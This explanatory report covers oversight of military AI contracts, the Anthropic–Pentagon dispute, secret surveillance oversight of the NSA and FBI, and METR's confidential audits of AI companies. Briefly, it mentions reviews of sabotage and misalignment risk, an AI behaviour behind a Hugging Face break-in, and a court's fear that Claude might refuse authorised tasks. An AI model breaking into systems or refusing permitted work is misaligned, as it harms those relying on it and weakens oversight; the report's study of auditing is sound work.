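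The rules on autonomous weapons are permissive. The contract bans independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department last rewrote in January 2023. It doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

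A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense well before a strike, for example by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, and the Department could consider that level of judgment appropriate. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Testing is important for safety, but a weapon that passes can still act without a person approving each target. A model could therefore help direct an autonomous weapon in a way that complies with the directive and the quoted contract term but crosses OpenAI's red line as most readers would understand it.

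The rules can also change, and the Department writes many of them. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. Among the quoted terms, only the reference to Directive 3000.09 includes the date of a particular version. The ban on directing weapons where "Department policy" requires human control has no date, and neither do the references to the Fourth Amendment and to executive and Department rules on intelligence. The two surveillance statutes appear with the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, but those years are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times since. Unpublished parts of the contract may fix the versions. If they don't, a new Department policy could permit a previously forbidden use without a change to the contract.

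There are strong reasons to let the law decide what the military may do with AI, even though a legal standard doesn't help outsiders find out whether the military obeyed it. Elected officials make the law, courts can interpret it, and it applies whichever company supplies the model. A supplier's usage policy is private, and the supplier can rewrite it. A military that used five models under five private policies might also find that the same task was allowed on one and forbidden on another.

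### The dispute with Anthropic

The "all lawful purposes" language came from the Department. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept a similar clause for a new deployment of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services.

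Anthropic objected to the clause partly because of the law and partly because of the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that legislators had not foreseen. On this view, surveillance can be legal even though legislators would have banned it if they had thought it feasible. For example, an officer who reads one person's public posts does little harm, but a model could read the posts of everyone in the country. Anthropic also believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person in control.

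The Department objected to letting a supplier decide. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Department call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander has good reason not to want to call a company in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) defended the Department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

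NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. The Department fought hard against a written ban, but this is only modest evidence about its plans, because a department with no such plans would also resist the ban if it objected on principle to suppliers setting limits. Its later agreement to OpenAI's surveillance language suggests that it could accept at least some written limits.

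OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a security risk, and asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater". He runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the Department's business, so his remark is weak evidence by itself, but nothing OpenAI has published refutes it.

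On the day OpenAI reached its agreement, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Department did so under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, as its appeal brief set out (Anthropic, 2026).

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its statutory authority. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

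*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled for the government on the second designation. On 25 September, the court held 2–1 that the Department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered necessary and authorised. The California court had found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. Both findings can be right, because a supplier that cannot alter a deployed model could still train the next one differently.

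The September ruling lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither tests whether the Department has used AI lawfully.

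"Lawful" has become the common standard. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their tools on classified networks. OpenAI's quoted terms date from February and March. The parties to a classified contract can amend it without telling the public, so outsiders who rely on those terms today are assuming they haven't changed.

### What auditors found inside ten projects

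The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published some evidence from inside the Department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, examines how the Department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six tenets for this work, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring.

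GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

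The answer about risks is the hardest to interpret, because a team that found risks may have tested more carefully than the four teams that reported none. The other two answers are more worrying, because officials had little reason to make their own projects look worse than they were. Some projects were at an early stage, though, and their teams might write monitoring plans later. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

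Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. The Department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). If GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of three in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. GAO did not draw them at random, so even that range isn't reliable, and GAO cautions against generalising.

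If the Department said that all its AI projects followed the tenets, one honest answer to the contrary would disprove it, even in a small survey. The survey can't disprove a claim that all the projects are lawful, because the tenets are guidance. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explaining that it isn't a binding department instruction. The four officials whose requirements didn't match the tenets could all have been running legal projects. The survey also ended in August 2025, months before OpenAI's agreement, so it is no evidence about how the Department uses OpenAI's models on classified networks.

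GAO also found weaknesses in the Department's capacity to check itself that don't depend on the ten projects. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and that the Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about matters such as their data and algorithms. So the Department can't fully examine at least some of the models it buys, and the suppliers can't fully see how it uses them.

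The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, as GAO summarises it, also changed the Department's definition of "Responsible AI" to include using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Under this definition, officials should avoid a supplier's ban on a lawful use, which Anthropic considered part of using AI responsibly.

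## Oversight bodies that work in secret

GAO could question Pentagon officials about their AI projects and publish the answers, but much of what intelligence agencies do is too secret for that. Most democracies instead give a few people security clearance to examine the evidence on the public's behalf. These overseers may be judges, legislators, inspectors or members of an independent board. They receive classified records, question the agency's officials and write a classified report or ruling. The government then removes whatever it considers too sensitive, and the public reads the rest, sometimes years later.

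When an oversight body works in secret, outsiders have to rely on its word instead of the agency's. That is an improvement if the overseer is less biased than the agency and has seen what the agency does. But an overseer that has seen only the agency's description of its work can be wrong even if it is honest and diligent. Surveillance is a good field in which to check how often this happens, because governments have declassified enough records to compare with what agencies told their overseers at the time.

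### Who appoints the overseers and who controls publication

The United States has four main kinds of overseer. Federal judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consider the government's requests in secret. Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee. Inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a separate body, reviews counterterrorism programmes. Britain divides the work between a committee of parliamentarians and a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office approves warrants and inspects the agencies. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, can review a single issue across every department involved.

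| Overseer | Who appoints it? | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US surveillance court | The chief justice, from serving federal judges | Yes, from the government | The executive, which must review significant opinions for release |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Yes, by subpoena | Usually the executive, though a chamber can vote to publish over the president's objection |
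| Inspectors general of the NSA and CIA | The president, with the Senate's approval | Yes, but senior officials can stop some inquiries on security grounds | The inspector general, after the agency removes classified material |
| PCLOB | The president, with the Senate's approval | Yes, from agencies; for anyone else it needs the attorney general | The board, after agencies remove classified material |
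| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Yes, unless a minister vetoes it | The prime minister can remove passages |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister | Yes | The prime minister can remove passages from the annual report |
| Canada's review agency | The cabinet, after consulting other party leaders | Yes, except cabinet secrets | The agency, after consulting departments about harm to security |

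Most of these bodies can get the documents they ask for, but they are less independent in deciding what to publish and when. Britain's committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019. He cleared it only after that December's general election, and it appeared in July 2020, once there was a new committee to publish it. The US Senate committee's study of the CIA's detention programme is more than 6,700 pages long, but the public has seen only a summary of about 500 pages.

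Who appoints an overseer matters partly because the same person or body can often remove that overseer. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

### The collection that the surveillance court misunderstood

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court certifications, valid for up to a year, that list the categories of intelligence they want. They also submit rules on whom agencies may target and how to handle Americans' messages. According to the director's office, the court checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, reviews the agencies' compliance record, and explains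 its decision in a written opinion.

The judges must therefore know how the collection works, and they learn that mostly from the government. Until 2011 they believed that the NSA was collecting separate messages to or from a target, plus certain messages that mentioned one. On 2 May 2011 the government told the court, in a letter it called a "clarification", that part of the programme collected whole "transactions". This part, known as upstream collection, intercepted traffic as it crossed the internet. A transaction could contain many messages, and if one of them mentioned a target, the NSA acquired them all, including any that Americans had sent each other about something else.

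The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 records that the court sent the government written questions and then follow-up questions. In July it told senior Justice Department officials that it might not be able to approve the collection. The NSA then manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had acquired in six months.

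About a tenth of the sample, 5,081 transactions, contained more than one message. Ten of these included at least one wholly domestic message, meaning that the sender and all the recipients were in the United States. The NSA estimated from this that it acquired between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions containing wholly domestic messages a year.

It had not looked for domestic messages in the other nine-tenths of the sample, the transactions with only one message. When the court asked about those, the NSA gave no estimate. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common there than among the bundles, so the court did the arithmetic itself:

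- Ten out of 5,081 is about 0.197%.
- Nine-tenths of 13.25 million is 11,925,000 single-message transactions.
- Multiplying the two gives roughly 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year.

The Japan Times (2013) reported that the NSA may have been collecting as many as 56,000 domestic communications a year "based on NSA estimates". That figure adds the court's 46,000 to the top of the NSA's range for bundles, so most of it came from the judge's calculation. The total could also be higher than 56,000, because the court's figure rests on only ten cases in the sample. Sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 22,000 to 86,000.

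Judge John Bates accepted the NSA's rules for choosing targets but ruled that its rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The law let the collection continue for 30 days while the government fixed the problem, and new rules restricting access to the riskiest material took effect on 31 October, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in a later opinion. In September 2012, *Memorandum Opinion* (Bates, 2012) found that the NSA's new measures to purge data it had already over-collected were enough to make the programme legal.

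The court worked hard once it knew about the problem, and it forced a real change. But it had already approved Section 702 collection in eight earlier cases without knowing about the bundles, and it learned of them from the government. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection programme.

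| What the government had misdescribed | When the problem began | When the court found out | When the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk collection of internet metadata | 2004 | After an NSA review finished in August 2009 | 2013 |
| Searches of bulk phone records | May 2006 | By March 2009 | 2013 |
| Upstream collection | Before the first Section 702 approval in 2008 | May 2011 | 2013 |

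The NSA had routinely searched the phone records using terms that did not meet the required standard, while repeatedly assuring the court that they did. In 2009 the court concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively", despite a special oversight regime that the court itself had ordered.

The eight approvals were reasonable evidence that the programme the government described was lawful, but very weak evidence that the description was accurate. Eight approvals were not much better than one, because they were all based on the same mistake.

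The agencies deserve some credit for reporting these problems to a court that could stop the programmes. Without their reports, the court might have kept approving the programmes. But an overseer who depends on self-reporting won't learn of violations that the agency hasn't noticed or has decided not to report, and outsiders most need an overseer in those cases.

The public learned of the ruling much later. In July 2012 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, got permission to reveal that the court had on at least one occasion found some Section 702 collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The government released a redacted version of the opinion in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the surveillance programmes controversial worldwide.

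Britain had a similar failure under a different system. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that it could not be sure it was storing and deleting intercepted data as the law required. Some MI5 staff had known about the problems for years. Judges in the commissioner's office had relied on MI5's assurances when they approved warrants. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since 2014.

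### The FBI's searches and a compliance rate of 98.9%

Agencies store what they collect under Section 702, and analysts can search it for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or, at the FBI, evidence of a crime. In May 2023 the government released a 2022 court opinion that described many improper searches by the FBI. One analyst had run a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that the campaign was "a target of foreign influence", as the Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported. Others had searched for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 Capitol riot and for people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests. The court noted that at least one set of improper searches had not given the FBI access to any unprocessed communications.

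That July the government released another opinion, from April 2023. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, drew attention to FBI searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The court also found that the FBI had made progress in reining in broad searches without a proper basis, though the Justice Department was limited in what it could examine.

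These violations became known largely because Justice Department lawyers audited the FBI's searches and reported the improper ones to the court. This is better than an agency checking itself, but the FBI is part of the Justice Department, and the judges relied largely on what the auditors found. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the searches, complained that no official had been punished for the violations.

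In April 2024, Congress required FBI staff to record a reason for each search about an American and get approval for it, and required the Justice Department to audit the searches. The reported number of these searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In March 2026, the government reported that the FBI's compliance rate was 98.9% among the searches the Justice Department had reviewed (ODNI, *Section 702 By the Numbers*, 2026).

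Both figures depend on which searches the FBI logged. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned of an FBI "filtering" tool whose searches nobody had counted or audited. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, describes the discovery and concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, defends the programme and gives a more innocent explanation. It says the tool was a drop-down menu that let agents narrow the results of a search to particular participants, some of whom might be American, and that officials had not thought of this as a new search. The Justice Department later decided that it was, and the FBI now records it as one.

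The two accounts are compatible, and the published rate can be misleading even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose an agency logs 7,000 searches, of which 77 (1.1%) break the rules, and runs another 2,000 that it doesn't log, of which 400 (20%) break the rules. The agency would report 98.9% compliance, but the true figure would be about 94.7%. Even a perfect audit of the logged searches would miss the difference. These numbers are invented, since no one knows how many of the FBI's uncounted searches were improper.

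In March 2026 the court issued another opinion about such tools, which was still classified when Congress began debating whether to renew Section 702. The opinion required the agencies to "re-engineer" their filter tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans, according to The American Prospect (2026). The public learned this detail from the administration's own talking points for members of Congress, which *The New York Times* obtained. On 9 June, three days before the law was due to expire, the Cato Institute (2026) reported that Wyden was being stonewalled in his efforts to get the opinion released.

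An AI system could make it much harder to decide what counts as a search about an American. For example, a model might summarise thousands of stored messages and mention an American in the summary. A log of typed search terms won't show this, so an overseer will find out only by learning how the tool works.

### A privacy board with one member

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can question agencies that outsiders cannot, and it has used that access to contradict them. In 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the NSA's bulk phone records programme, which the surveillance court had approved for years, had no sound legal basis.

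The board is supposed to have five members, no more than three of them from the same party, and it needs a quorum of three to conduct business. It lost its quorum in 2017 after hurrying to finish several classified reports, according to emails that The Intercept (2017) obtained. It lost its quorum again in early 2025, when the Trump administration removed three Democrats and left one Republican, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of those removed, told Hendrix in an interview that the board can't act as a board without a quorum.

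Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that a judge had ruled the removal of LeBlanc and Edward Felten illegal. The government appealed, and the ruling did not restore the quorum. In April 2026 Williams was still PCLOB's only member.

PCLOB still publishes reports. On 2 April 2026 it issued a staff report that praised Section 702, found that compliance had improved, and warned that too few searches about Americans could cause the FBI to miss threats. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said the report "should not be taken seriously". The board replied that it was following staff-report rules it had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

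That answers the question of whether the board could issue the report, but the critics were mainly concerned about independence. When members of both parties agree after seeing the same secret evidence, outsiders who know nothing about the evidence can still learn something from the agreement. This report can't show such agreement because the board had only one member left after the president removed the others. Its factual details, including its account of the FBI's filter tool, may still be useful, especially where a court opinion or another agency's figures can confirm them.

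### One-sided hearings and technical expertise

Critics have long called the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it rejects very few applications. Judge Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, said in 2013 that counting rejections was the wrong way to judge it. Over three months that year, about a quarter of applications changed substantially before the court ruled on them. The 2011 opinion also suggests that the court does not simply approve whatever it receives.

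The complaint about one-sided hearings is stronger. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government, so nobody is there to argue against it. An ordinary judge who reads classified evidence in private also hears only one side, but the requester has at least filed a public challenge. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2024. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the court must now appoint outside advisers, known as friends of the court, when it reviews Section 702 certifications, and it has express power to hold officials in contempt.

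These advisers can attack a legal argument, but they are less able to notice a factual mistake because they mostly read the same government filings as the judges. In 2010, a lawyer opposing the government would probably have argued about the collection the court thought it was approving, while an engineer with access to the equipment might have asked what happened when several messages travelled together.

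Technical staff are therefore very important to these bodies. The court can appoint advisers with technical expertise, and Britain's commissioner has a panel of technology experts. But in 2011 the judges depended on the NSA to draw the sample, read it and classify what it found. Felten, one of the two PCLOB members in the 2025 ruling, is a computer scientist, so the board lost technical expertise as well as a vote when he was removed.

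It makes sense for agencies to do most of the checking, because they understand their own systems and a small outside staff couldn't read 50,440 transactions in a few weeks, let alone inspect every database. It would also make sense for the overseer to choose some of the samples, test some of the tools directly and interview the engineers without their managers, so that it has a chance of finding a problem the agency hasn't reported.

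### How much of this reaches AI

Oversight bodies have published little about intelligence agencies' use of AI. In 2022 the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department completed a joint evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into its work. They did not publish it, and the ACLU later sued to obtain it and other records. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a report in 2025 on facial recognition at airport checkpoints. Canada's review agency has begun reviewing how the country's security agencies use and govern AI. The congressional committees can ask about AI in closed hearings, but outsiders often can't tell whether they have.

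Some important uses also fall outside the surveillance court's review. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War restricts using personal data that the government buys to surveil Americans. The court reviews collection under the surveillance statute, but an agency doesn't ask its permission to buy phone locations from a broker. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be mainly responsible for checking compliance with that contract term. Either could demand the prompts and logs without having to disclose that it had reviewed them.

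### When a second agency confirms a secret

Sometimes another government agency vouches for a secret claim. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

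The NSA didn't name the affected systems. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, calling such a warning "quite rare." The warning was also confusing because Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical attack against the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

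On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists about the discovery of weaknesses in encryption algorithms now in use. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it was separate from Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

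Whitehouse's statement cleared up the confusion with the published research, but it is unclear how much it added to the NSA's assurance that the discovery was real. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it.

Suppose an outsider was 70% confident that the discovery was real after the NSA's warning, and that Britain would confirm a real discovery 90% of the time. If British cryptographers had checked the mathematics themselves, they might confirm a mistaken one only 2% of the time, and their confirmation should raise the outsider's confidence to about 99%. If they had trusted the NSA, they might confirm a mistaken one 60% of the time, and confidence should rise only to about 78%. An outsider who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should end up at about 87%. These figures are invented,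 but they show why one sentence about how the British had checked would have helped outsiders a lot.

The higher figure seems more plausible because the British centre is part of GCHQ, which employs its own cryptographers. They can check a mathematical attack by working through the argument, without relying on anyone's account of what happened. An agency's conduct is much harder to check, and the surveillance court had no equivalent way to verify what the NSA was collecting.

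Both agencies already wanted organisations to adopt the new cryptography faster, so a frightening discovery suited them. Whitehouse used it to argue that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". But he left those deadlines unchanged and told people not to worry about their bank accounts, which an agency trying to exploit a scare would be less likely to do. The companies supported their claims with an expensive commitment, bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

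The confirmation covers only part of what the companies claimed. They also said that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. There is a strong security case for hiding the methods and the names of the algorithms. But the companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, which outsiders would need to judge whether the reporting was prompt.

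## Confidential audits of AI companies

In a confidential audit, an outside organisation examines a company's non-public evidence and publishes its conclusion, or as much of it as the company allows. Unlike a judge on the surveillance court, who can order the government to answer questions, an outsider examining an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show, though some companies have agreed to show a lot. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, carried out several such examinations in 2026 and was unusually open about the conditions it had accepted.

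### From scope to publication

The company and the auditor first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. Most outside examinations have covered much less. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was recommending a role it wanted for itself, and has since got at OpenAI, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

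The scope of an audit can also shrink after work begins. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that METR did not verify the split.

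The company then decides what the auditor may see. When METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic showed it unreleased models' benchmark scores, shared measurements from training runs and made researchers available to interpret the figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

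An auditor that holds several rivals' secrets is an obvious target, so companies have good reason to be careful about access. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) also explained that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename.

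Nearly all the evidence in a confidential audit comes from the company. The auditor can compare records, question staff and sometimes run tests, but it can't easily tell whether a file is missing. The surveillance court had the same problem when it relied on the NSA's account of its own data collection.

Companies usually get to read an auditor's draft. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. METR's agreements have differed a lot on this. METR sent four companies a draft of its May report on them a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. For a September summary about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first version, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. METR presumably wouldn't have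 approved something it thought was false, but readers of the final text can't tell whether an edit corrected a mistake or softened a criticism.

The company can usually redact confidential passages before publication, and under some agreements it can stop the report altogether. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. A regulator with the full text could tell whether the redactions hid anything important, even if it couldn't disclose the redacted material to the public.

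### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend largely on how much the auditor has to assume about the company's honesty.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In effect, the auditor assumes that the company has supplied the right model and accurate records. An auditor at AAL-2 sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. A dishonest company could still fool this auditor, but a misleading description would not be enough, and the company would probably have to hide or falsify records.

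At AAL-3 the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the relevant systems and procedures across the company. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion, so the audit no longer depends on the company's honesty.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as the baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

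To rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, an auditor has to establish that no hidden training run, undisclosed copy of the model or deleted log contradicts what it saw. Interviews can't establish that. The auditor would need reliable technical ways to check what the company's computers had been doing, and enough expert staff to keep up with a company that changes its systems every week. Secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware that can show which code it ran, might provide some of the technical checks. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research and early trials.

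An AAL measures confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company was breaking its own rules.

Before 2026, AI companies had committed in writing to little outside checking. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks, with totals ranging from 8% to 35%. These scores measure what companies promised, and a company can allow more outside checking than it promised.

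### How METR's terms changed during 2026

METR's agreements with companies show how much the details matter.

| METR's work | What METR examined | What the company controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March: review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other non-public material | Which parts of its own report the public could read |
| May: Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models and non-public information about their use | Redactions and a silent exit, but no approval of the text |
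| 20 October: review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report | The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings | Whether METR could publish |
| 5 November: assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |
| From October: employee-like access at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal tools, in its offices | Some redactions, but no veto over the conclusions |

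The Opus 4.6 review shows why an auditor has to specify which text it examined. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, one dated 11 February and one received on 3 March. It expected the public report to resemble the second, and committed to publishing an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinions. Without that commitment, Anthropic could have revised its report and kept citing a review of an earlier version.

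The terms for the four-company report were an important improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements because the companies had no right to approve the public text. But a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not then reveal that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether more than four companies originally took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

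METR mentioned redactions in that report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It allowed some interesting supporting details to be removed without telling readers where. By November it was describing every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, which is much better for readers because they can see how much of the argument is missing.

METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began with a team of six. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require some redactions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. A team in the building can hear about problems that nobody would have thought to put in a file for auditors, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to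 stay.

### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The most detailed of these examinations is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI doing part of the research.

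Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, and METR dated each one by when most employees could use it.

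That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of models. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

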